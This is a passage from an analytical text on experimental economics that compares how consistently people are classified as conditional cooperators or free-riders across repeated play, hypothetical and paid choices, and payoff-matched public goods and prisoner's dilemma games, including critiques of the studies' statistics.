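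Cooperation declined in Magdeburg and Trento but not in the studies with longer gaps. Sass and Weimann suggest that cooperation wears off when people repeat a game soon afterwards and recovers if they stay away long enough. This fits the timing, since cooperation declined with gaps of minutes, a week or a month but not with gaps of ten weeks or more. None of these studies varied the gap while keeping everything else the same, however, so the explanation remains a guess. Sass and Weimann also suggest that paying people after each session, as Volk and colleagues did, may have encouraged them to look cooperative. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the groups were anonymous and newly drawn each time, and the Nottingham students, who did not expect a repeat, did not become less cooperative either.

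### From hypothetical to paid choices

A repeat is also useful for checking whether people do for money what they say they would do. Before the 259 Verona students played their paid prisoner's dilemma, Fallucchi and colleagues had them answer an online survey that included a hypothetical one. The students completed it at least a week before coming to the laboratory. The survey presented the game as a story about two people with €10 each, and its payoffs differed from the paid ones, so that students could not simply copy their earlier answers. The labels compare as follows:

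| | Paid: conditional cooperator | Paid: free-rider | Paid: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hypothetical: conditional cooperator** | 176 | 34 | 4 | 214 |
| **Hypothetical: free-rider** | 11 | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| **Hypothetical: other** | 15 | 6 | 4 | 25 |

With the "other" group split into unconditional cooperators and mismatchers, 187 students (72.2%) had the same label both times. That is a higher share than in any of the repeated contribution tables, but kappa is only 0.18, about half as large as in those tables. Roughly four in five students were conditional cooperators on each occasion, so 66% would have matched by chance. Guessing that every student would be a conditional cooperator would have been right for about 78% of them, compared with 72.2% when using their hypothetical survey answers.

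Students' survey answers still partly predicted how they played for money. Of the students who were conditional cooperators in the hypothetical game, 82% were also conditional cooperators when they played for money, compared with 58% of the other students. The survey missed most of the free-riders, as 34 of the 48 students who free-rode for money had said they would cooperate conditionally.

Thirty-four students moved from conditional cooperation to free-riding, while 11 moved the other way. Real money is a more likely cause than the change in payoffs. Exploiting a cooperative partner would have gained a student €10 in the story but only €4 in the laboratory, so the payoffs alone should have made free-riding less tempting. The students were also playing for the second time, so drift of the kind seen in Magdeburg could have added to the effect.

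Fallucchi and colleagues also tested whether personality and attitudes could predict who would cooperate conditionally when playing for money. The survey covered the five standard personality dimensions, altruism, trust, willingness to return favours, attitudes to risk, rule-following and views on what one ought to do in the game. When they entered all the scores together, only the hypothetical game and patience were significant predictors. They had expected more patient students to be more likely to cooperate conditionally, but found the opposite. Together, the scores explained about 2% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of scores. When they examined the questions individually, two about gifts and favours also had some predictive value.

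This conflicts with what Volk and colleagues found using the same ten-item personality questionnaire. In their first session, the estimated chance of being a conditional cooperator rose from 13% for the least agreeable student to 86% for the most agreeable. Their sample was small and they used a different game, so the relationship may not hold generally. Measurement error could also hide a moderate correlation. Agreeableness scores from the questionnaire have a test-retest reliability of about 0.71 over six weeks. If we take 0.37 as the reliability of the label, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.3 × √(0.71 × 0.37), or about 0.15, which is smaller than the correlations of about 0.21 that Fallucchi and colleagues had planned their sample to detect.

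## Comparing types between a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game

Even when people play the same game twice, only about two in three are classified as the same type both times. Eichenseer and Moser tested how many people stay the same type when the game changes. In December 2018 they recruited 232 experienced US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and had each of them play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in one sitting. The session took about 13 minutes and paid $2.85 on average.

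### One sitting, two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, players who sent gave all 10 of their points to the other player, who received 20. The public goods game followed the Zurich rules, and points were worth the same in both games.

The prisoner's dilemma came first for 120 people and the public goods game came first for the other 112, so practice or tiredness could not consistently affect the same game. The computer drew everyone's role only at the end, so nobody knew how others had behaved in the first game when they played the second.

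Eichenseer and Moser then gave each person a label for the two second-mover answers in the prisoner's dilemma and another for the contribution table, using Thöni and Volk's rule. Rows in the following table are labels from the prisoner's dilemma and columns are labels from the public goods game ("PGG"):

| Prisoner's dilemma | PGG: free-rider | PGG: conditional cooperator | PGG: unconditional cooperator | PGG: triangle cooperator | PGG: other | Total |
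|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-rider** | 27 | 44 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 78 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 4 | 125 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 134 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| **Mismatcher** | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Total** | 32 | 184 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 232 |

The labels from the two games are clearly related (p < 0.001 in a chi-squared test, which compares the table with what we would expect if the labels were unrelated). But we want to know how closely they are related, which this test doesn't measure.

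### Why 93.3% is less impressive than it looks, and 34.6% more

Of the 134 people who conditionally cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, 125 (93.3%) also did so in the public goods game. Of the 78 who free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma, only 27 (34.6%) free-rode in the public goods game. Eichenseer and Moser conclude from these figures that the prisoner's dilemma identifies conditional cooperators well and free-riders poorly.

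In the public goods game, 184 of the 232 people (79.3%) were conditional cooperators. Given this base rate, about 79% of a group picked at random would be conditional cooperators, so we would expect most of the 93.3% even if the prisoner's dilemma didn't help predict people's types in the public goods game.

An even better comparison is with the 98 people who did not conditionally cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, of whom 59 (60%) did so in the public goods game. The difference between 60% and 93% is substantial, but much smaller than the 93.3% figure suggests on its own.

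The 34.6% misleads in the opposite direction. Of the 154 players who had not free-ridden in the prisoner's dilemma, only five (3.2%) did so in the public goods game, so free-riders in the prisoner's dilemma were more than ten times as likely as other players to free-ride in the public goods game. The 34.6% also could not have been higher than 41%, because 78 players free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma and only 32 (13.8% of all players) did so in the public goods game.

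The same comparisons can be made starting from the public goods game:

| Label in one game | Same label in the other game | Base rate in the other game | Rate among people without the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma | 93.3% | 79.3% | 60.2% |
| Free-rider in the prisoner's dilemma | 34.6% | 13.8% | 3.2% |
| Conditional cooperator in the public goods game | 67.9% | 57.8% | 18.8% |
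| Free-rider in the public goods game | 84.4% | 33.6% | 25.5% |

Twenty-seven people were free-riders in both games. They make up 34.6% of the 78 free-riders in the prisoner's dilemma and 84.4% of the 32 in the public goods game, so the percentages in the second column differ only because the prisoner's dilemma had more free-riders.

A correlation avoids this problem because it is the same in both directions. If each person scores 1 for having a label and 0 otherwise, the correlation between the games is 0.40 for conditional cooperation and 0.43 for free-riding. By this measure, the prisoner's dilemma is about as informative about free-riders as about conditional cooperators. Both correlations are near the upper limit that personality psychologists used to report for behaviour in two different situations.

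The 93.3% figure is still the right one to use when recruiting conditional cooperators. But it is a poor measure of how far cooperation is a trait, because it would have been high in any group where nearly everyone cooperates conditionally.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa summarizes the whole table in one number. Of the 232 people, 154 (66.4%) have the same label in both games: 27 free-riders, 125 conditional cooperators and 2 unconditional cooperators. Mismatchers have no counterpart in the public goods game, and triangle cooperators have none in the prisoner's dilemma.

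To find the agreement we would expect by chance, we multiply each label's share in one game by its share in the other:

- free-riders: 33.6% × 13.8% = 4.6%
- conditional cooperators: 57.8% × 79.3% = 45.8%
- unconditional cooperators: 4.7% × 3.0% = 0.1%

These add up to about 51%, nearly all from conditional cooperators who would have matched by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.664 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506), or 0.32.

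The kappa of 0.32 between games is low, but labels from repeated play of the same game don't agree much better. In the study by Volk and colleagues, students also kept their label 66.4% of the time from one session to the next, with a similar kappa. Switching games therefore seems to reduce agreement very little. If we treat 0.37, a typical kappa for repeated contribution tables, as the reliability of a label in either game, Spearman's correction raises the agreement between games from 0.32 to 0.32/0.37, or about 0.86.

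I would not put much weight on 0.86, however, and neither should the reader.

The students in Volk and colleagues' study waited ten weeks or more between sessions, so some may have changed, while Eichenseer and Moser's American participants went from one game to the next within minutes and could remember what they had just chosen. If labels repeat more reliably within one sitting, the correction overstates the agreement between games. With a reliability of 0.6, the same kappa of 0.32 would become only 0.53. The two studies also used different people and slightly different rules for assigning types from the table. To measure how much changing the game reduces agreement, experimenters would need the same people to play each game twice in the same period, but Eichenseer and Moser's participants played each game once.

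Volk and colleagues' students switched between conditional cooperation and free-riding in both directions, but the Americans switched mostly in one. Among them, 44 people free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma and conditionally cooperated in the public goods game, and only 4 did the reverse. If both switches were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million tries. So the change of game matters, but it mostly moves people in the same direction, which can leave their order unchanged, as it did with Carla and Anna.

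Because one game had so many more free-riders than the other, at most 173 of the 232 people could have had the same label in both, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.49.

### How closely people match the others

Eichenseer and Moser also compared the amounts in the contribution tables, which the type labels largely leave out. For each prisoner's dilemma type, they fitted a straight line relating people's contributions to the average contribution of the others.

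For every extra token in the others' average contribution to the public goods game, people classified as conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma gave 0.83 tokens more, and those classified as free-riders gave 0.39 more. The fitted lines for both groups start close to zero. When the others give all 20 tokens, the lines predict 16.5 tokens from the conditional cooperators and 7.5 from the free-riders. The 11 unconditional cooperators gave the most of any type when the others gave nothing, about 3.4 tokens, but that estimate is imprecise because the group is so small.

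About a third of the entries were zeros. Linear regression is poorly suited to such data, because some people might have gone below zero if the game had allowed it. Eichenseer and Moser repeated the analysis with a Tobit regression, which accounts for such limits, and the gap between the two slopes hardly changed.

The clusters tell a similar story. In this sample, hierarchical clustering produced four groups, with no separate group for tables without a pattern:

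| Cluster in the public goods game | People | Conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma | Free-riders in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-maximiser | 43 | 26% | 72% |
| Weak conditional cooperator | 90 | 50% | 41% |
| Strong conditional cooperator | 93 | 80% | 11% |
| Unconditional high contributor | 6 | 67% | 0% |

The more people gave in the public goods game, the less likely they were to free-ride in the prisoner's dilemma. We would expect this if people differ in how cooperative they are and the two games have different thresholds for classifying someone as a cooperator. It is also the best argument for separating weak from strong conditional cooperators, since the two groups behave very differently in another game.

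If we merge the weak and strong groups again, the main figures are close to the earlier ones. Of the conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, 88.8% were conditional cooperators in the public goods game, and 39.7% of the free-riders were own-maximisers. Kappa is slightly lower, at 0.28.

### Why free-riders in one game give in the other

Fifty-one of the 78 people who free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma gave something in the public goods game. There are at least four possible reasons: the rule for reading the tables may be too lenient, some people may have misunderstood the public goods game, the payoffs differ, and the prisoner's dilemma forces an all-or-nothing choice.

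Lenient classification explains little. It is the easiest explanation to check, because the complete tables are available. Clustering added 11 people to the 32 who gave nothing in any row, but only 4 of those 11 had free-ridden in the prisoner's dilemma. The other 7 had conditionally cooperated. Free-riders in the prisoner's dilemma had an average slope of 0.39, and 27 of them had a slope of exactly zero, so the other 51 must have averaged about 0.60. That means they gave, on average, about 60 cents more for every extra dollar from the others, which is not free-riding on any reasonable definition.

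The payoffs are a less promising explanation than they first appear, because in both games other people gain two points for each point a player gives up. If someone sends 10 points in the prisoner's dilemma, they give up 10 and the other player gets 20. If someone puts 20 points into the shared pot, they get 8 back, so they give up 12, and the other three players get 24 in total. A player who puts a fixed weight on the total that goes to cooperative partners should therefore make the same choice in both games, unlike Anna in the earlier example, whose two games had different rates.

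People were more generous in the public goods game, although other common motives would make them less generous there. If players care about how much each person gains, giving to the pot does less good, because three people share the 24 points. If they feel guilty about doing better than others, they should feel worse in the prisoner's dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator leaves them with 30 points and the other player with none. In the public goods game, a player who gives nothing while three others give everything ends with 44 points, and the others still have 24 each.

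One difference in the incentives is in the right direction to explain the result. Each person's contribution table had a one-in-four chance of counting, whereas the second-mover answers in the prisoner's dilemma had a one-in-two chance. Someone who enjoys seeming generous, even if only to themselves, could therefore do so at a lower expected cost in the table. This wouldn't matter to people who care only about the resulting payoffs, because a lower chance of counting reduces the expected cost to them and the expected benefit to others in the same proportion.

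Eichenseer and Moser suggest misunderstanding as an explanation, assuming that the contribution table is harder to follow than the prisoner's dilemma. In that case, the prisoner's dilemma would give a more accurate count of selfish people than the public goods game. Participants had to answer control questions correctly before finishing, but they could keep trying until they did, so someone could have passed by guessing repeatedly.

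The nine mismatchers, probably the people most likely to have been confused, provide a little evidence for this idea. None of them free-rode in the public goods game, and seven were conditional cooperators. But nine people are too few to settle the matter, and *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that telling players which strategies earned the most had no significant effect on their contribution preferences.

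The all-or-nothing choice accounts for much of the same behaviour. Of the 47 people who free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma but were in one of the two conditionally cooperative clusters, 37 were weak conditional cooperators. Like Elena, they may have defected because they couldn't give only part. Andreozzi and colleagues offered a middle option in Trento, and 33 of their 134 players began with a conditional rule other than exact matching, such as sending half in reply to a full transfer. The remaining 10 Americans are harder to explain this way, because they matched the others almost one for one in the public goods game and so should have had no trouble choosing between everything and nothing.

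Eichenseer and Moser's design can largely rule out lenient classification, but it can't separate misunderstanding from the effect of the all-or-nothing choice, because both predict a somewhat cooperative contribution table and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. It also can't isolate the effect of having three partners instead of one, because other features of the game changed along with group size. One way to narrow down the explanations is to make the payoffs identical in both games. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010) used a two-person public goods game in which giving everything or nothing paid the same as cooperating or defecting in their prisoner's dilemma.

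### Buryat students in Siberia

Online workers in the United States are a narrow sample, and they never saw one another. Rostovtseva, Weissing and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of game face to face in *Sex differences in cooperativeness*. They recruited 208 students in Ulan-Ude, in southern Siberia. All were Buryats, a people of Mongolian origin. After they excluded some participants, mainly pairs who knew each other, 97 men and 97 women remained.

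Groups of four strangers of the same sex sat around a table and played three rounds of a public goods game. They were not allowed to communicate and learned only how much the pot had returned, not what each person had given. Each player then played four prisoner's dilemmas, one with each member of another group. Both players chose at the same time. They earned 5 tokens each if both cooperated and 2 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator earned 1.

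Rostovtseva and colleagues sorted people by their pattern of contributions over the three rounds. "Unconditional cooperators" gave at least 15 of their 20 tokens every time, and "self-oriented" players always gave fewer than 10. Others started high and fell, started low and rose, or gave almost nothing in at least one round after giving more in another. These types differ from those based on the contribution table, because someone who gives 15 tokens in every round may be a conditional cooperator in a generous group.

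Among the women, unconditional cooperators in the public goods game also cooperated most often in the prisoner's dilemmas, significantly more than the self-oriented players, those who started low and the occasional free-riders. Among the men, the tests found no significant differences between types. Rostovtseva and colleagues write in their summary that behaviour in the two games was linked in both sexes, but their tests support this only for women. The tests also don't show that the link differs between men and women. The study had fewer than a hundred men spread over five categories, so it could easily have missed a moderate link among them.

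Still, noisy measurement is not an obvious explanation for the men's result, because their behavior varied less than the women's within each game. Half of the men made the same choice in all four prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 29% of the women. For both sexes together the figure was 39%, about three times the 13% expected if everyone had cooperated at random at the overall rate of 45%. The men's contributions in the public goods game also varied less from round to round. In Doris's terms, the men's behavior was stable within each game but not detectably consistent across the two.

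The link between women's behaviour in the two games could come from their experience in the first game rather than from any lasting difference between them. Everyone played the public goods game first, with feedback after each round. Women's behaviour in it depended on their group, with unconditional cooperators often grouped with other unconditional cooperators, and occasional free-riders with other occasional free-riders. After three rounds in a generous group, a woman may have expected more from strangers in the prisoner's dilemmas, and after three rounds in a stingy group she may have expected less. Eichenseer and Moser avoided this problem by withholding the results of both games until the end.

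## Comparing choices when both games pay the same

Many people who free-rode in Eichenseer and Moser's prisoner's dilemma cooperated in their public goods game. They may have responded to the format, treating a shared pot differently from a choice between two options. They may also have responded to the stakes, because exploiting one cooperative partner gained them 10 points and exploiting three gained them 12. The format and the stakes changed together for everyone in the experiment, so even a much larger sample could not have separated their effects.

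Payoffs affect how much people cooperate. Clark and Sefton found that second movers returned cooperation less often when doing so cost them more. *Translucent Players* (2016) lists experiments in which contributions to a shared pot rose with the marginal per capita return and with the number of players. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014) cites others in which players cooperated more when mutual defection paid less.

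To isolate the effect of the format, an experimenter has to change the format while keeping the payoffs the same. Blanco and colleagues did this with one pair of two-person games. Mullett, McDonald and Brown did it with three pairs in *Cooperation in public goods games predicts behaviour in incentive-matched binary dilemmas* (2020), and had the same people fill in a full contribution table for each public goods game.

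### From a pot to a prisoner's dilemma

The matching starts from an ordinary public goods game. Four players have 20 points each, and the experimenters multiply the pot by 1.4 and divide it equally. The marginal per capita return is therefore 1.4/4 = 0.35, and each player earns

20 − own contribution + 0.35 × total contributions.

Now suppose players may give only 5 points or 20. If all four give 20, the pot holds 80 points and each player earns 0.35 × 80 = 28. If all four give 5, the pot holds 20 points, and each player earns 7 from it on top of the 15 points kept, or 22 in total. If Anna gives 5 while the others give 20, the pot holds 65 points and pays everyone 22.75, so Anna ends with 37.75. Working out the last case in the same way gives this table:

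| | Other three give 20 | Other three give 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna gives 20** | Anna 28, others 28 each | Anna 12.25, others 27.25 each |
| **Anna gives 5** | Anna 37.75, others 22.75 each | Anna 22, others 22 each |

Anna earns 9.75 points more by giving 5 than by giving 20, whatever the others do. But all four players earn more if everyone gives 20 than if everyone gives 5, so Anna faces a prisoner's dilemma. Mullett and colleagues could now give her the same decision twice, once in the bottom row of a contribution table, where the others give 20 on average, and once as a choice between two options in a grid. If she cares only about how many points each person gets, she should choose the same way both times, whether she is selfish, generous or averse to inequality.

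The grid game differs from the pot only in that the other three players vote, and the majority's choice applies to all three. As a bloc, they earn more by cooperating whether Anna cooperates (28 points each instead of 27.25) or not (22.75 instead of 22), so their cooperation is less of a sacrifice than three separate contributions would be. The vote doesn't change Anna's payoffs, but she might feel she owes the bloc less.

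Everyone also played each grid game against a single opponent. The prisoner's dilemma then has the payoffs of a two-person pot with the same multiplier, in which each player gets back 0.7 points for every point contributed. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 4.5 points, compared with 9.75 in the version with three others, which is the only version that matches the four-person pot exactly.

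### Stag hunts and hawk-dove games

In the linear pot, every point adds the same amount. Mullett and colleagues also used two pots in which it does not. If players contribute T points in total, they share

- 1.4 × T in the linear game,
- (0.07 × T)³ in the convex game, where each extra point adds more than the one before,
- (800 × T)^0.4 in the concave game, where each extra point adds less.

In the convex game, four contributions of 20 produce 5.6³ = 175.6 points, or about 44 per player. A player who gives nothing while the others give 20 each keeps 20 and gets 18.5 from the pot, for a total of 38.5. So a player earns more by cooperating if the others do. But a lone contributor gives up 20 points and gets back less than one. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

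The concave game becomes a hawk-dove game, in which a player earns more by defecting if the others cooperate and by cooperating if they defect. The payoffs in the grid correspond to cooperators giving about 7 points and defectors giving none. Cooperating can't mean giving all 20 points here, because if all four players did that, each would end with about 21, hardly more than they started with.

*Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* (Hauert, Michor and colleagues, 2006) had already set out a general framework for such links in evolutionary biology. EvoLudo's online guide of the same name shows how a shared-pot game changes from one kind of dilemma to another as contributions reinforce or discount each other.

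A second mover facing three cooperators has these choices:

| Pot | Game in the grid | Earns by cooperating | Earns by defecting | Each of the others loses if the player defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Prisoner's dilemma | 28 | 37.75 | 5.25 |
| Convex | Stag hunt | 44 | 38.5 | 25.5 |
| Concave | Hawk-dove | 26.5 | 32 | 1.5 |

The choice in the stag hunt is easy because cooperating is better for everyone. The published grid lists a payoff of 28.5 for defecting, but the formula gives 38.5. If players saw the lower number, cooperating looked even better to them than it did in the public goods game.

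The hawk-dove game is a poor test of generosity. A player who cooperates loses 5.5 points, while the other three gain only 4.5 in total. Someone who wanted to maximize the group's earnings would therefore defect, so defectors aren't necessarily selfish. The game can still show whether people choose the same way in two formats.

### Payoff-maximisers and non-investors

Mullett and colleagues recruited 117 people through the research website Prolific and kept the 114 who answered every question. Players saw the pots and the grids in random order. For each pot, they could move a slider along a graph to see how the payout grew with total contributions. They then filled in a 21-row contribution table.

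The usual rule, applied to the linear pot alone, classified 78% of players as conditional cooperators and 11% as free-riders, much as in earlier studies. But Ben's row of zeros in the linear pot could mean either that he worked out that giving never pays or that he simply doesn't put money into pots. The convex pot distinguishes the two, because a selfish player who understands it gives all 20 points once the others give enough.

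Mullett and colleagues therefore wrote down what a perfect example of each type would do in all three tables. A perfect conditional cooperator always matches the others, a perfect payoff-maximiser gives whatever earns them the most money, and a perfect non-investor always gives zero. For each type, they squared the difference between the player's entry and the perfect example's entry in every row, added up the squares and assigned the player to the type with the smallest total. This made 79 people (69%) conditional cooperators, 12 (11%) payoff-maximisers and 23 (20%) non-investors.

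This does more than split up the old free-riders, since only 13 people had given zero throughout the linear table and 35 now fell outside the conditional cooperators. A player who always gives less than half of what the others give is closer to giving nothing than to matching them. Elena, who gives a quarter of her points when everyone else gives everything, would be a non-investor if she filled in all three tables the way she filled in the first.

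The models of the two selfish types, the payoff-maximiser and the non-investor, differ in only four rows. Three are in the convex table, where, by the formula, giving everything earns more than giving nothing only when the others average 18 points or more. The fourth is in the concave table, where the models differ by a couple of points. Someone who gives more than about 10 points on average in the three convex rows and zero everywhere else counts as a payoff-maximiser.

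The choices in the grid suggest that many non-investors had missed those rows rather than objected to investing. In the stag hunt, where the grid showed directly that cooperating paid more, 83% of the non-investors cooperated.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, also found few signs of people who refuse to invest. They had 148 people in Norwich fill in contribution tables for the Zurich game and three others in which players earned most by contributing some of their tokens. The best amount was always 7 in one game, fell from 9 to 4 as others gave more in another, and rose from 4 to 11 in the last. The screen showed what each token would earn in the pot and in the player's private account. The typical player who gave little or nothing in the Zurich game gave almost exactly the selfishly best amount in the others, whereas a committed non-investor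 would have given nothing in all four. Perhaps showing the value of every token turned would-be non-investors into payoff-maximisers, in which case the two types would again differ only in their arithmetic.

The same experiment shows that types can carry over between pots. Players who matched the others one for one in the Zurich game typically did so in the other games too, but only where matching left the group better off. Where matching would have meant giving less than was best even for themselves, they gave the amount that earned them the most. Only four of the 148 people systematically chose amounts that made everyone worse off in all three new games.

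In Mullett and colleagues' study, 100 players also changed their behaviour depending on the pot, on average in the direction that earned them more. Of the other 14, nine matched the other players exactly in all three tables and five gave nothing in any of them.

### Preference reversals

In this experiment, a preference reversal means cooperating in one format and defecting in the other when both pay the same. Mullett and colleagues counted only clear cases. In the linear game, giving 20 points corresponds to cooperating and giving 5 to defecting. A player reversed if he gave 20 but defected in the grid, or if he gave 5 or less but cooperated in the grid. A player who gave 12 could not show a clear reversal, whatever he chose in the grid.

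The published percentages translate into these numbers of people, for second movers facing three cooperators:

| Game | Gave little to the pot, cooperated in the grid | Gave the cooperative amount, defected in the grid | Reversals among all 114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (linear) | 3 of 24 | 32 of 60 | 30.7% |
| Hawk-dove (concave) | 8 of 27 | 34 of 53 | 36.8% |
| Stag hunt (convex) | 11 of 13 | 7 of 77 | 15.8% |

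The three percentages average 28%, the figure that Mullett and colleagues report. This average understates the disagreement because it counts everyone who gave an in-between amount as consistent. Of the 254 responses that could have shown a reversal, 95 (37%) did.

Of the 95 reversals in Mullett and colleagues' data, 73 were cases where people cooperated in the public goods game but defected in the matrix game. Only 22 went the other way, half of them in the stag hunt, where cooperating was plainly the better choice. The paper's discussion mistakenly says that this second pattern was the more common one.

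The split is in the same direction as in Eichenseer and Moser's experiment and about as lopsided. With payoffs matched, it was 32 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 44 to 4 in their experiment. The correlation between the two formats was no higher with matched payoffs either. Among the 84 people whose contributions were clearly high or low, the correlation between giving to the linear pot and cooperating in the grid works out at 0.32, compared with 0.40 for conditional cooperation and 0.43 for free-riding in the unmatched games. The samples and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that unequal payoffs had greatly weakened the correlation.

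The 32 people's choices also weaken another explanation for the American results, that some players defect because they want to give part of their money and can't. These players gave all 20 points in the table, where they could have given any amount. Having only two options doesn't generally make people less cooperative, at least in groups of four. *Does the size of the action set matter for cooperation?* (Gangadharan and Nikiforakis, 2009) found that such groups cooperated more when players had fewer amounts to choose from.

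The voting bloc doesn't explain much either. Of the same 60 people, 28 still defected against a single opponent whose cooperation was a real sacrifice, even though cooperating now cost them less and helped the other person more.

Carelessness should have produced reversals in both directions. If everyone had slipped at the same rate, the 60 high contributors would have made two and a half times as many reversals as the 24 low contributors, but they made ten times as many. Mullett and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the 37 people who got a practice question wrong or failed a check grid in which one option was better for everybody. Reversals fell only from 28% to 26%. Some reversals must still be noise, since people often change their answers even when they repeat the same game. Nobody in this experiment answered the same question twice, so the amount of noise can't be measured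 directly.

The remaining difference is how each format presents the choice. The grid showed the final amounts, 37.75 for defecting and 28 for cooperating, while in the pot game players had to add their share of the payout to the points they kept. Players also fill in the table by entering a number for each contribution the others might make, which may suggest matching. That can't fully explain the matching, because the matchers in Norwich stopped when it made no sense, but the Norwich screen did more of the arithmetic for its players.

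### Predicting choices from labels and from whole tables

The type labels only partly predicted choices in the prisoner's dilemma against three others. All 13 of the traditional free-riders defected, but so did 58% of the conditional cooperators, so the conditional cooperator label predicted a player's choice little better than chance.

Mullett and colleagues found a significant effect of type only when second movers faced one opponent. Their test could not detect the effect against three opponents because every free-rider defected, so the regression could not produce a finite estimate and returned a p-value of 1. If type were unrelated to choice, the probability that all 13 free-riders would defect would be about 1 in 600. The small groups also make the other estimates very imprecise. According to the appendix of the manuscript version, *Cooperation in Public Goods Games Predicts Behavior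 in Incentive-Matched Binary Dilemmas*, the odds that a payoff-maximiser would defect against one opponent were between 1.7 and 112 times those of a conditional cooperator.

The labels also leave out most of the information in players' tables. To use more of it, Mullett and colleagues fitted a curve to each player's 21 entries and used its starting level, slope and curvature to predict whether the player would defect in the grid. Players whose curves started higher, rose more steeply or bent upwards more were less likely to defect.

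Mullett and colleagues measured the accuracy of their predictions with McFadden's pseudo R-squared, which is 0 if a model fits no better than a forecast that gives everyone the same chance of defecting and 1 if it predicts every choice with certainty. It was 0.102 for second movers and 0.025 for first movers, whose choices the researchers predicted from a single contribution made without knowing what the others gave. A weaker link is unsurprising for first movers, since their choices also depend on their beliefs.

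Mullett and colleagues describe the improvement over the labels as dramatic, but the comparison isn't fair. The 0.102 comes from a regression that pools all three games, and they describe no adjustment for which game a choice came from. Second movers defected 54% to 67% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and hawk-dove games, but only 10% to 14% of the time in the stag hunt. A forecast that ignored the players and used each game's average would score about 0.18. Since people's tables curved upwards most in the convex game, part of the model's success may come from differences between games rather than between people. Differences between games are less likely to explain the result for the starting level. People gave less to the convex pot than to the concave one when others gave little, so differences between those two games would have made a high starting level look like a sign of defection.

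Within the prisoner's dilemma alone, a similar calculation from the published figures gives the new scheme's three labels a score of about 0.09 against one opponent and 0.03 against three. The whole table may well predict better than a label, as it did when Gächter and colleagues used people's earlier tables to predict their later contributions, but a score of 0.102 isn't enough to show that here.

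### No better within a game than across games

The main argument for a trait comes from comparing how well a player's different tables predict the same choice. If people have a separate strategy for each payoff structure, a player's table for one pot should predict his choice in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoff structure better than his tables for the other pots do. If people have a general willingness to cooperate, all his tables should predict it equally well. Mullett and colleagues fitted nine models, one for each combination of pot and grid, and estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the sample 10,000 times. The tables from the matching pot predicted no better than the others. They conclude that prosociality is a trait that affects behaviour under all three payoff structures.

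The finding fits that conclusion, but it would also appear in several other circumstances, such as a lack of data. Only 12 people were payoff-maximisers, whose tables change most sharply from pot to pot. Players who roughly match the others in every pot fill in nearly the same table each time, so their three tables make nearly the same predictions. Nearly everyone cooperated in the stag hunt, so there was little variation to predict.

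The nine models' uncertainty intervals overlap a great deal, which is only weak evidence that the models are equally good. When two models predict the same people's choices, their accuracy rises and falls together depending on how easy the sampled choices are to predict. One could therefore be reliably better than the other even though their intervals overlap. A sharper test would redraw the sample repeatedly and record the difference in accuracy between the two models each time.

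Habit is another possible explanation, since players filled in three tables of 21 rows one after another. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* warns, about a different game, that a long run of very similar decisions may make people consistent for its own sake. Players who settled into a pattern in the first table and kept to it would make the tables interchangeable even if they had no general trait.

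In the grids, Mullett and colleagues also told second movers that the others had cooperated, but never asked what they would do if the others had defected. The grids therefore can't distinguish people who cooperate only in return from people who always cooperate. This probably affects few people, since among the Americans in Eichenseer and Moser's experiment, only 11 of the 145 who cooperated with a cooperator also cooperated with a defector. Still, Mullett and colleagues' experiment links contribution tables to a willingness to return cooperation, and can't show whether people withhold cooperation from defectors in both formats.

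### The analogy with risk aversion

Mullett and colleagues found that behaviour in one format predicts behaviour in the other, but that more than a quarter of responses reverse outright. They reconcile these seemingly conflicting results by comparing prosociality to risk aversion.

Economists measure attitudes to risk in several ways, such as asking people to choose between two gambles or to say how much each is worth to them. The results are often inconsistent, and the same person may choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. Even so, people who are more risk-averse than others when choosing are likely to be more risk-averse when pricing too. On this view, each task calls for its own strategy, but the same degree of risk aversion affects what a person does in all of them. An economist with a good model of both tasks could estimate a person's risk aversion from one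 and use it to predict their behaviour in the other.

Prosociality would work in the same way. Anna might, for example, decide what to put in a pot by starting from what the others gave and subtracting something, but decide what to do in a grid by comparing the two amounts she could earn. A more prosocial person would subtract less in the pot and need a larger gain before defecting in the grid. Cooperation could then be more common in pots than in grids, as it was in the linear and concave games, while people kept their rank order across the two formats, even though some labels changed and some preferences reversed.

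The analogy is also a problem for anyone who hoped to find a stable social preference parameter. With payoffs matched, a fixed weight on other people's earnings predicts the same choice in both formats, so a model must also include something about the format to explain a reversal. Mullett and colleagues don't say what, and they don't estimate a person's prosociality in one format and apply that estimate in the other. For risk, they say, such predictions become possible "once one has a robust model of behavior in each task". They had no such model for either format here, so the trait they propose is still an interpretation of a modest correlation.

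## Changing the payoffs to see who switches type

In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter, Lee and Sefton had people play the sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, whereas Mullett and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and changed the format. The study came out as a working paper in 2022, online in 2024 and in print in February 2026.

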